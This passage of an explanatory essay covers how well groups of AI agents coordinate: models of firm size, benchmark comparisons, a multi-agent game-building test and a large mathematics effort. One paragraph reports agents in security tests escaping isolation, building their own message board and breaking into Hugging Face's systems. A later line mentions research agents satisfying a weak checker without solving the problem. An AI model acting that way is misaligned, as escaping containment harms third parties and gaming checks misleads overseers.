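Between the top and bottom rows, the best size grows 29-fold while output per member only doubles. The peak also becomes very flat. At a coordination ability of 0.99, a firm of 20 produces only about 5% less per member than a firm of 174. So when coordination ability is below 1, the formula gives only weak reasons for a firm to be very large, and a small drawback of size that it leaves out could determine the best size.

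### When coordination ability passes 1

Above a coordination ability of 1, members gain more from building on each other's work than they lose in attention, and output per member rises without limit as the firm grows. Imas and colleagues call an AI above this point supercooperative. If buyers want enough of the product, one giant AI firm can undercut all smaller ones. The advantage of size builds slowly at first. At a coordination ability of 1.05, growing from a thousand agents to a million raises output per agent by 41%.

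They think AI might pass this point because copies of one model share the same internal representations, can hand over their complete working state, and can pursue a common objective, whereas people also have their own careers to pursue. Current agents are well below 1. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord (2026) of 0.48 to 0.68, which in their example would make two to four agents the best size. That estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, one of the main reasons to run many agents at once.

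The model has four regimes for AI. "Minimal AGI" matches the average person working alone in competence and coordination ability. "Supercompetent" AI is better than every human at every task but does not coordinate well enough to pass 1. "Supercooperative" AI passes 1 without beating the best people at every task, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) does both. The table gives results for the twelve specialists (the coders and writers) and the two coordinators. Running one copy of the AI costs 1, and a person can get 0.25 outside these firms.

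| Regime | AI's score at both tasks | AI's coordination ability | Best size of an AI-only firm | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay | Coordinators employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 2 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | No limit | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 1 |
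| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | No limit | 0.27 | – | 0 |

All twelve specialists keep their jobs in every row, although their pay falls as AI makes the product cheaper. Coordinators earn more than specialists under supercompetent AI because they make a highly skilled but poorly coordinated workforce more productive. Coordinators add little once the AI coordinates better than they do.

"No limit" applies only where demand is practically unlimited. In the example's niche market, buyers will take at most 200 units, and fewer than four copies of the superintelligent AI could supply them all. Firms may therefore grow and then shrink. Better coordination first makes a larger workforce worthwhile, but if it keeps improving, a smaller workforce can produce all that buyers want.

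Large changes can come well before the AI's coordination ability reaches 1. In a variant where people could earn 1 elsewhere, Imas and colleagues hold the AI's task scores at 4 and raise its coordination ability from 0.80. At about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. In another variant, people and AI work in the same firm, which replaces its specialists a few at a time as the AI gradually gets better at the tasks.

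### Which results depend on the formula

Imas and colleagues admit that their formula is a little "ad hoc". They chose the figure of 1.75, and the best size depends heavily on it. With a coordination ability of 0.75, a figure of 1 would give a best size of three, and a figure of 3 would give 11. Other examples in the paper use figures from 0.02 to 3. The jump in competence from 1.8 to 5 also depends on the choice of a harmonic mean, which heavily penalises anyone who is bad at one task.

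The claim that competence leaves the best size unchanged is also an assumption, and it holds because the formula keeps competence and coordination ability in separate terms. In practice, a more competent agent might make fewer mistakes for its colleagues to fix, which would make a larger group workable. The hidden-profile results also suggest a link, because Claude Mythos 5 groups were far better than other models' groups at pooling their facts. If the two abilities tend to improve together, a model that gets better at its tasks may also support larger firms.

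Under weaker assumptions, Imas and colleagues prove a more general threshold that does not depend on 1.75 or on the harmonic mean. One AI firm comes to dominate a very large market if its output keeps growing faster than its number of agents. If its output grows more slowly than that, every firm becomes tiny compared with the market. This result is close to what the theory assumes, since a firm that always gains from growing will obviously outgrow its rivals. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI providers would probably stop a real firm from growing without limit.

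The model also leaves out the firm's internal structure. It uses one number for everything that helps or hinders cooperation, so it doesn't distinguish a firm in which an orchestrator assigns the work from one in which equals share a forum. It also averages everyone's coordination ability, so one bad coordinator among a hundred hardly changes the result. But if that coordinator were the orchestrator, it could ruin the work of all the others.

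### Whether cheaper markets will shrink firms

In this model, a coder and a writer can combine their skills only by joining the same firm. In Coase's theory, they could also trade, with the coder paying the writer for each manual. The model therefore includes the cost of organising work within a firm but leaves out the cost of buying it from outside, which AI agents could also change.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make searching, communicating and contracting cheaper. People do most of the work of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that they are kept, and agents may be able to do all of it for very little money. An agent can ask for many quotes at once and keep dozens of negotiations open for months, because it uses computation rather than a person's time. Shahidi and colleagues predict significant shifts in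 what firms make themselves and what they buy.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines bargaining so cheap that a delivery truck's AI agent could pay a street's residents for the truck's diesel fumes, or take another route if that cost less. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, suggests that a deal that takes $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. Krier also expects companies to use many specialised agents, because running a very general model for every task is expensive. The essay is mainly about pollution, noise and other harms to third parties, but cheap bargaining between specialised agents would also remove one of Coase's reasons for having firms.

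The forecast that firms will shrink follows from Coase's rule only if the cost of organising does not also fall. Coase noted that the telephone made it easier both to run a distant branch and to deal with a distant supplier. He concluded that an invention makes firms smaller if it cuts the cost of using the market by more than it cuts the cost of organising. The wholesaler's ten services illustrate this.

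| Change | Extra cost of buying each service | Organising cost | Services at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $4 | $1, $2, $3... | 4 |
| Agents halve the cost of buying | $2 | $1, $2, $3... | 2 |
| Agents halve both costs | $2 | $0.50, $1, $1.50... | 4 |
| Agents halve the cost of buying and cut organising costs by three quarters | $2 | $0.25, $0.50, $0.75... | 8 |

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh think organising costs may fall a lot, because the obstacles to very large firms seem to come from human nature. People communicate slowly and mostly dislike work. A firm can also use the records of its agents' work to train them further, then copy each improvement to every agent it runs. If the same agents are good at several kinds of work, one firm may spread into many industries. In a model that Koh built with Chen and Elliott in 2023, many specialised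 firms can suddenly turn into a few large ones as organising costs fall and the skills that different markets need overlap more.

The cost of using markets may also fall less than it first appears. If everyone can send tailored job applications with almost no effort, employers must sort through far more of them. When agents compare prices, sellers may make prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it did not. Krier acknowledges that some costs will move to computing, privacy and setting up the agents, and that courts must still enforce the deals.

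Trust seems to me the largest difference between the two costs, because agents with a common owner can share confidential records and have no reason to bargain with one another. Agents from two companies may find each other in seconds, but each must still protect its company's secrets and check what the other tells it. Buying may therefore become much cheaper for standard products, which a buyer can test, while firms may bring work that depends on private records in-house. This agrees with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction that firms will centralise as local knowledge becomes easier to copy. The main counterargument is that copies of one model share blind spots, so a firm might still want to buy a second opinion from a supplier that uses a different model.

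Early data do not settle the question. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others of the same age and have fewer layers of management. These firms might be buying more from outside, or they might have replaced employees with agents. Because the figures count only people, a company with three employees and 10,000 agents would look tiny. Imas and colleagues recommend counting employees and rented AI together.

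For Coase, a firm exists wherever somebody has the authority to direct work from hour to hour. The company buys its rented agents' computation on a market, but it also directs their work in this way, so by his standard the three people and the 10,000 agents make up one large firm.

### Who directs a very large AI firm

The model defines a firm as choosing its own size and members to maximise profit, with nobody directing it, and this includes the giant firm. Coordination ability includes clear communication, shared norms and how closely members' aims match the firm's. An AI firm's output per agent therefore keeps rising only if its agents' aims do not drift apart as it grows. Imas and colleagues explore what follows if AI reaches that point, but they do not show how to reach it.

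Agents can also cooperate well on something their principal never wanted. Imas and colleagues cite, among other failures, an episode during security tests in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up their own message board, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They count this as a breakdown of alignment caused by weak organisational control. The episode also took considerable coordination, and researchers who measured only how much a group gets done could mistake some of that ability for progress.

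In the model, firms stop using human managers once the managers add nothing to output. Real managers also notice when a firm is doing something its owners would not want, but the model assigns no value to this. Owners could keep managers for this reason, and the formula gives a rough estimate of the cost. Under the ASI regime, a firm of a million members with one human coordinator for every 99 agents would produce about 2% less per member than an AI-only firm of the same size. The coordinators' lower pay would offset less than half of that loss.

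Even that cost could be enough for a firm to lose its market, because in the model a rival with slightly lower costs takes the whole market. Firms might be able to keep their human managers only if the law required every firm to do so. The estimate also treats each manager as an average member of the firm, but a manager who had to approve every decision would hold up all 99 agents.

A firm might instead keep people only for its final decisions. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which a decision passes along a chain, and each member may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. The best order ranks members by the probability of correcting an error divided by the probability of introducing one, with the highest ratio last. Suppose a person corrects 60% of errors and introduces one in 5% of sound decisions, a ratio of 12. An AI that corrects 80% and introduces errors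 in 4% has a ratio of 20, so the AI should make the final decision. But the model applies where everyone agrees on the right action, so a firm can't use it to decide who should choose its goals.

Williamson treated loss of control as a drawback, but it also limits what a bad owner can do. The head of a human firm depends on managers and workers who may object, delay or resign. An owner whose agents carried out every order exactly would not need anyone's agreement. Krier's answer is that an agent should serve its user only within the AI provider's terms, and the provider should operate within the law. The agents of a giant firm would then refuse some of the owner's orders, if the provider had trained them to and the owner could not retrain them.

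## Controlled tests of one agent against many

In Imas and colleagues' model of the firm, coordination ability limits how large an AI firm can grow. Only experiments can show how well real agents coordinate, and the most direct experiments give the same task to one agent and to a group.

Early research mostly catalogued failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted 14 kinds of group failure into three categories. Specification failures start with the instructions, such as when an agent's role is unclear. Misalignment between agents includes cases where one agent ignores or misreads another's message. Verification failures happen when nobody checks the result properly. Imas and colleagues cite failure rates of 41% to 87% from this research. These rates do not show whether a single agent would have done better, and a group that fails on 60% of its tasks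 is still useful if one agent fails on 80%.

### Five ways to organise the same models

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the missing comparison. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from small ones such as GPT-5 nano up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompts and tools stayed the same, and only the organisation changed:

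- A single agent worked alone for up to ten steps.
- In an independent group, three agents worked without any contact. The system then joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In an orchestrated group, an orchestrator divided the task among three helpers and reviewed their results, for up to five rounds.
- In a debating group, three agents exchanged arguments for three rounds and tried to reach a consensus.
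- A hybrid group had an orchestrator but also let its helpers message one another.

None of these designs used prices or bids, which are central to the Economy of Minds experiment.

All nine models attempted four of the six task sets, and eight attempted the other two, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 by then. This gave 260 combinations of model, design and task set. The table gives the average score of the single agents and the relative change for two of the group designs.

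| Task | Single agent | Independent group | Orchestrated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: questions for a junior analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench: office jobs such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Terminal-Bench: computer jobs done by typing commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
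| PlanCraft: crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Orchestration raised the finance score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Debating groups gained 74.5% in finance and were the best design for web search (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%). In PlanCraft, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, with losses ranging from 39.1% for hybrid groups to 70.0% for independent groups. Across all six tasks, the average group did 0.3% worse than a single agent. The Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench figures are the least certain because each model attempted only 20 problems from each.

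Kim and colleagues examined records of individual runs to see why finance and crafting had such different results. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, turned to the company's filings, and then spent its remaining steps following one lead after another, without researching the question broadly enough. In a multi-agent run, an orchestrator assigned news and regulation to one helper, filings to a second, and the effects on operations to a third. The helpers could work at the same time, and each found information the others had not.

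A single agent crafted a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and moving six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid. An orchestrated group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. But looking up a recipe takes no time, and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs only produced messages for the third agent to read.

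The independent groups did poorly partly because of how the system combined their answers. If two of three agents find the right answer, a vote will recover it, but joining the three answers may not. We can therefore learn little from these results about groups that make many separate attempts and have a reliable way to pick the best, as OpenAI's agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem.

### What the error figure measures

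Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, debating groups 7.8 times, hybrid groups 5.1 times, and orchestrated groups 4.4 times. Imas and colleagues cite the 17.2 figure as evidence that uncoordinated groups magnify mistakes.

The 17.2 figure is an estimate of how much extra work a group does because its agents fail to coordinate, which Kim and colleagues derived from the tokens in the records of each run. For example, if a helper misreads the year on a filing and two others base calculations on it, the group may still catch the mistake and answer correctly, but it will have used tokens on work it has to throw away. The figure can't mean 17.2 times as many wrong answers, because single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and failed on 53.4%, and 17.2 times that failure rate is more than 900%.

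The paper has a separate ratio for wrong answers, which divides a group's failure rate by a single agent's. Independent groups failed on 63.0% of tasks and a single agent on 53.4%, so their ratio is about 1.2. Across the designs, the ratio is roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

The measured rates of factual error are easier to interpret than the 17.2. Groups whose agents checked one another, through an orchestrator or a debate, had error rates that averaged 22.7% lower than a single agent's, and 31.4% lower in finance, where numbers are easy to check. Independent groups had rates 4.6% higher. Orchestrators were especially good at catching omissions, such as when a helper forgot a fact the group had already established. Hybrid groups, which had the most complicated rules, also had the most crossed messages and conflicting assignments. These problems affected 12.4% of their work, compared with 1.8% for orchestrated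 groups.

The amplification figure explains little about the scores. Kim and colleagues used one value per design for all six tasks, so it cannot explain why orchestration helped in finance and hurt in PlanCraft. It also had no clear effect by itself once they controlled for other measures, such as how many turns a group needed for each success.

### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues also wanted a rule for deciding when to add agents. They fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the score, to all 260 results. In their calculation, the effect of a larger group is proportional to

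0.040 − 0.236P

where P is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect is positive when one agent does badly and disappears when P reaches 0.040/0.236, or 0.17. That corresponds to a single-agent score of about 45%, and above it the formula predicts that extra agents make things worse.

Some limit of this kind is plausible, because an agent that already solves most of the tasks leaves a group little to improve, while messages between agents take just as much computation. The rule held for 15 of the 16 pairings of model and task on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models on web search. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best group. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. With 100 questions, a gain of three points could easily be luck, especially since it comes from the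 best of four designs, but a gain of 14 points probably isn't.

The exact threshold of 45% is less reliable. Debating groups did better than a single agent at office work, even though the single agent already scored 62.9%, and orchestrated groups did worse than a single agent at Terminal-Bench, even though it scored only 34.4%. The 0.040 in the formula is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 were exact, that interval would put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

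The 260 results also come from only six sets of tasks, and results on the same tasks tend to be similar, so they provide less information than 260 independent experiments would. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a pattern this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.004 for the term that produces the threshold. When Kim and colleagues allowed for the grouping of results by task set, it rose to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They call the threshold their most robust finding, but the result that survives this check is that groups score higher on tasks where single agents score higher. That is unsurprising and doesn't show whether adding agents helps. Developers can use 45% as a rough warning, but a single agent's score of 50% isn't enough reason to reject a group.

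The full formula, with 20 parameters, correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it, compared with 20% for a random choice. But for all three newer models, it wrongly predicted that hybrid groups would be best.

Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents for only two models, testing groups of up to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating groups peaked at a smaller size, and orchestrated groups gained little beyond five agents. In Imas and colleagues' example, an agent's skill at its own task has no effect on the best group size. The stronger model's better results in smaller groups are evidence against that assumption, but weak evidence, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

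One reason that large groups struggled is the growth in turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average. For a group of n agents, Kim and colleagues estimated

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The study's average budget was 4,800 tokens per attempt, and 157 turns would leave about 30 tokens for each, enough for a sentence or two. Kim and colleagues conclude that groups beyond three or four agents run out of room to think. But they fitted the formula to groups of at most four, and their budget is very small by current standards. Anthropic's 45-agent search for software flaws used 27 million.

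### Groups that only spend more

Kim and colleagues meant to match the total reasoning tokens used by single agents and groups, but some of their other figures do not fit with equal token use. Single agents could take at most ten steps, while a debating group could take 27 (three agents taking three steps in each of three rounds) and the helpers in an orchestrated group could take 45. Single agents and orchestrated groups had almost the same overall success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the orchestrated groups must have used about three times as many tokens.

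This makes the losses in the study more convincing than the gains. Extra computation cannot explain why groups did so badly at PlanCraft, but it might explain part of the 80.8% gain in finance. A single agent with 30 steps could have followed more leads than one with 10, but nobody tested how well it would have done.

Tran and Kiela controlled spending more closely when they compared a single agent with five kinds of group. They counted only thinking tokens, which a model uses for reasoning before it answers, and left out the prompt and the final answer. A question like theirs might ask which river runs through the town where a company's founder was born. The five kinds of group were:

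- a chain, in which a planner orders the steps and each agent passes its result to the next
- a team that works on separate subtasks at the same time
- a team with fixed roles, including a fact-finder and a sceptic
- two debaters who criticise each other's answers
- several agents that answer separately, with a judge to choose between them

The chain is the closest match to a single agent because both reason one step at a time. The only real difference is that the chain has to put its intermediate results into messages.

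With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 37.6% for the chain and 38.0% for the debaters. These gaps are small, so the result mainly shows that working in a group didn't improve scores. The single agent's lead was clearer in some cases. For example, DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model scored 38.3% alone on the harder questions and at most 33.2% in any group.

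The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 60.0% alone on the other set of questions and 66.0% both in a chain and as debaters. Tran and Kiela found a likely cause in how Google's service handles budgets. A single call to Gemini produces much less visible thinking than the user asks for, and several calls together produce more. The scores also suggest that the limits hardly affected the groups. When Tran and Kiela cut the budget from 500 tokens to 100, the single agent fell from 60.0% to 36.8%, but the chain fell only from 66.0% to 65.4%. Its score should have fallen much more if its agents had really shared just 100 tokens.

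Their result may not carry over to finance questions, where a helper can add new facts by reading a company's filings. A second agent working on a riddle about founders and rivers brings no new facts and can only help with the reasoning. The two studies are compatible if groups help gather information but add little to reasoning about it, although a single agent with enough time could also read the filings.

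In *Swarm Scaling* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates what groups gain from that extra spending. Clark (2026) quotes his main results in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 475*. Running ten times as many agents is worth about as much as letting one agent use three to five times as many tokens. Ord expresses this with λ, a parameter economists use for the loss when people working on the same thing get in each other's way. If each agent uses the same number of tokens, n agents are worth n^λ times as much as one, so nothing would be lost if λ were 1. Ord estimates that λ is 0.48 to 0.68 for AI agents, which is the range Imas and colleagues cite.

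For a group of n agents to match a single agent, each member needs 1/n^λ as many tokens. The members work at the same time, so the job also takes 1/n^λ as long, but the group uses n/n^λ times as many tokens in total. The table applies Ord's range to three group sizes.

| Agents | Time needed, compared with one agent | Total tokens, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% to 51% | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
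| 10 | 21% to 33% | 2.1 to 3.3 times |
| 100 | 4% to 11% | 4.4 to 11 times |

On this account, a group of agents works faster than a single agent but costs more as it grows. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, because an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly accelerate AI research, would be less likely if agents gained less from working in parallel. Clark expects the returns to rise as agents learn to coordinate.

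The formula assumes that a single agent with 100 times as many tokens is a feasible alternative to a group. This is not always true, because that much reasoning may not fit in one context window. For very long tasks, a group may be the only way to make good use of that much computation.

### A game built by up to 80 agents

The models in both comparisons date from 2025. Anthropic tested newer ones in August 2026, on a job where agents depend heavily on each other's work. It gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based, open-world fantasy game played in a web browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a store of code. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview.

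Anthropic also tried three prompts. The first told the agents to form teams and work together. The second specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third appointed one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling interfaces. Anthropic therefore compared the models on two measures of how the agents had worked together.

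One measure was the share of contributions that agents merged. Programmers working together each change a private copy of the code and then propose to merge the change into the main version. If somebody else has altered the same lines in the meantime, the two changes conflict and one of the programmers has to resolve the conflict. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents make 45 pairs and 80 agents make 3,160, so if every pair is equally likely to conflict, eight times as many agents would have about 70 times as many conflicts.

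The other measure was code sharing, the average proportion of an agent's files that others wrote, weighted by how many lines the agent wrote in each file. An agent that never works on a shared file scores zero. An agent that wrote all of one 100-line file and 25 lines of another scores 0.15. If it had written only the 25 lines, it would score 0.75.

The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, were bad at merging changes and got much worse as the groups grew. With 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them. The agents edited the same files, ran into conflicts and abandoned their work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but the typical agent wrote almost everything in its own files, without being told to. This avoided conflicts, but it also meant that the agents hardly collaborated.

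Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, was the only one to combine a high rate of merging with a fair amount of shared code, though other models were better at other things. A Mythos Preview group found more than six times as many software flaws as an Opus 4.8 group, but on the game, agents of both models kept to their own files. This supports Imas and colleagues' decision to treat competence and coordination ability as separate, since a large gain in competence came without an obvious gain in coordination.

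Low code sharing can be reasonable, because human programmers often give each part of a program an owner so that they can work without constant discussion. It becomes a problem when the parts have to fit together, as the map, combat and characters of a game do. A high rate of merging does not prove good work, since agents can merge bad code. The smallest group had ten agents, so the experiment cannot show whether one agent with the same budget would have built a better game.

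The choice of prompt made little difference, and appointing a chief executive did not save any of the games. One likely reason is that the chief executive was another copy of the same model. A human manager may know things the staff do not, but this one knew no better than its subordinates what makes a game fun. Anthropic says that models have poor taste in games and still need a lot of human direction.

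Giving orders also does not resolve conflicts in the code. To keep 79 agents from making conflicting changes, the chief executive would need to know which files each job will change before work begins, and in a new program many of those files do not exist yet. This resembles Hayek's objection to planning boards, but here the missing knowledge is about the agents' own unfinished work.

Kim and colleagues found something similar when they mixed strong and weak models in the same group. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong helpers scored two to five points higher at web search than a strong orchestrator with weak helpers. The differences are small, but they suggest that a group's performance depends more on the agents doing the work than on the one directing them.

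*The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) offers a more optimistic explanation. Mollick, who teaches management, used to think people would have to design organisations for agents as carefully as they build companies. He now thinks models can learn to organise themselves, which would make an appointed hierarchy unnecessary. That could be true of Sonnet 5, which coordinated fairly well, but it does not fit Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, whose agents needed more help coordinating than any of the three prompts provided.

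### When more agents help

Extra agents help most when a task splits into parts that they can finish without waiting for each other. This seems to matter more than how hard the task is. Kim and colleagues gave their finance and crafting tasks almost the same complexity score, 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet finance showed the largest gain from adding agents and crafting the largest loss. A wholesaler with 100 separate shipments to forecast can divide them among many agents, but a single agent is better suited to planning a delivery route in which each stop depends on the one before.

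The parts of the task should also need different information. Three agents that each search a different set of records can find more than a single agent could with the same number of steps. If they all reason about the same page, they mostly repeat each other. A group is also worth considering when one agent cannot hold all the material at once.

Somebody has to combine the results and catch mistakes, which takes little work only when an answer is easier to check than to find. A computer can check that a set of accounts adds up or that a formal proof is valid. But no program can test whether a game is fun, so 80 agents could spend 12 hours working on one without learning that it was bad.

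Finally, the time saved has to be worth the extra tokens. Suppose one agent would take ten hours and use $100 of computation. At a λ of 0.5, four agents would finish in five hours for $200. Saving five hours is worth the extra $100 to a company whose website is down, but not to one whose report is due next month. If there is no hurry, the developer can first let a single agent spend up to $200, and try a group only if that fails.

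## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. The largest group in the controlled tests had 80 agents and failed to build a playable game.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid initially at rest can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up, while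 its total energy stays finite. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used OpenAI's tools on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their drafts and got no answer. OpenAI denies having seen their work but cannot rule out that de-identified data from their sessions helped improve its models.

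### How OpenAI organised the agents

On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August, and they set agents built on it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups and let them message only their own group. It asked some groups to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth, and others to prove that solutions can blow up.

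One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that smooths a fluid's motion. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved it for a fluid with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and write new prompts. The 10,000 agents that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

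OpenAI imposed less structure within the groups. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, described the design in an interview with Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*. The description is included in a Chinese translation by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说*. An agent can message another at any time, and the message goes straight into the other agent's context. The agents work out for themselves how to use this, and some have become something like middle managers. OpenAI suggests sensible ways to communicate, and the model was trained on a great deal of text about how people organise their work.

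The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. On average, each of the 10,000 agents sent 270 messages, or one every 20 minutes, and wrote 13 million tokens. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so most of the average agent's effort went into its own work. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison used to estimate the cost of the whole effort, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's figure of "millions of dollars".

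### Brown's estimate

Brown told Patel that the main reason to use many agents is to save time. A model does better the longer it thinks, but nobody wants to wait years for an answer. At the average speed of OpenAI's agents, one agent would have needed about 100 years to write 130 billion tokens. Brown added that a group is less efficient than a single agent, because no member has the whole context.

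According to 林's translation, Brown would give the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit for the Millennium result. Brown gives most of the credit to the model, and thinks large groups get too much attention because they are new and striking. Imas and colleagues extend the estimate to recent breakthroughs in general, and contrast coordination among agents with one agent's ability to work on a long task. Brown knows the system well and has little reason to play down multi-agent research, but Brown's estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement. OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent, so it had no equal-budget comparison.

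OpenAI has published measurements for up to 16 agents. On some tests, four agents finish in half the time at twice the cost, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5, within Ord's range. If the same λ held for 10,000 agents, they would be 100 times as fast as one. A single agent would have needed 8,800 hours, or about a year, but only 1% of the tokens. This extrapolates far beyond 16 agents, and Brown says that the gains depend heavily on the task. Mathematics divides up fairly well, web search even better, and writing a novel very badly.

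Brown's 10% also depends on how one divides the credit. Suppose that 10,000 agents with an older model would have failed, as would one agent with the new model in the time available. The Shapley value would then assign half the credit to the new model and half to the use of many agents. For the agents' share to fall to 10%, a single agent with the new model would have to achieve 80% of what the group did. That is plausible if a proof after a year is worth nearly as much as one after four days, but 10% is too low if speed matters most.

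Imas and colleagues also report, citing OpenAI's researchers, that agents trained together easily settle into working separately instead of dividing the labour. A likely reason is that few of the messages agents send early in training are useful. Reading messages uses tokens and rarely helps, so agents that ignore them score better, and training reinforces this habit before any agent has learned to write a useful message. The same habit could explain why the agents in Anthropic's game experiment kept to their own files. OpenAI has tried to overcome it by training agents to cooperate, but the number of messages does not show how many helped.

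### What separate attempts can do

A large group can succeed without any cooperation if it makes enough attempts. If each agent has a chance p of solving a problem and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a solution, at least one of 10,000 agents will succeed 99.995% of the time, and on average ten will. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the group succeeds only 1% of the time. A better model can therefore raise the group's chance of success from 1% to nearly 100%, with the same number of agents and no messages between them. This supports Brown's emphasis on the model.

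The calculation assumes that somebody can recognise a correct answer. If ten agents are right and 9,990 are wrong, picking an answer at random works 0.1% of the time, which is no better than using one agent. A vote would not help, because so few agents are right. Even a checker that accepts every correct answer and only 1% of the wrong ones would pass about 100 wrong answers along with the ten correct ones. More attempts also give agents more chances to satisfy a weak checker without solving the problem, as a group of a hundred research agents did in another case.

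Lean is a much stricter checker, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one the Clay Institute asked about, but that is far easier than checking the whole proof. According to OpenAI, the agents found their proof first, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. The agents must therefore have had some way to tell good arguments from bad ones during the search. 许 reports in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员* that the agents learned to review one another's work.

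### When copies fail together

The formula also assumes that agents fail independently, but copies of one model might all overlook the same idea. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the model has a blind spot that makes every copy fail, and that otherwise each attempt has a one-in-600 chance of success. A single attempt still has an overall chance of one in a thousand.

| Number of attempts | Chance of success if attempts are independent | Chance of success with a possible shared blind spot |
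|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 48.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 60.0% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 60.0% |

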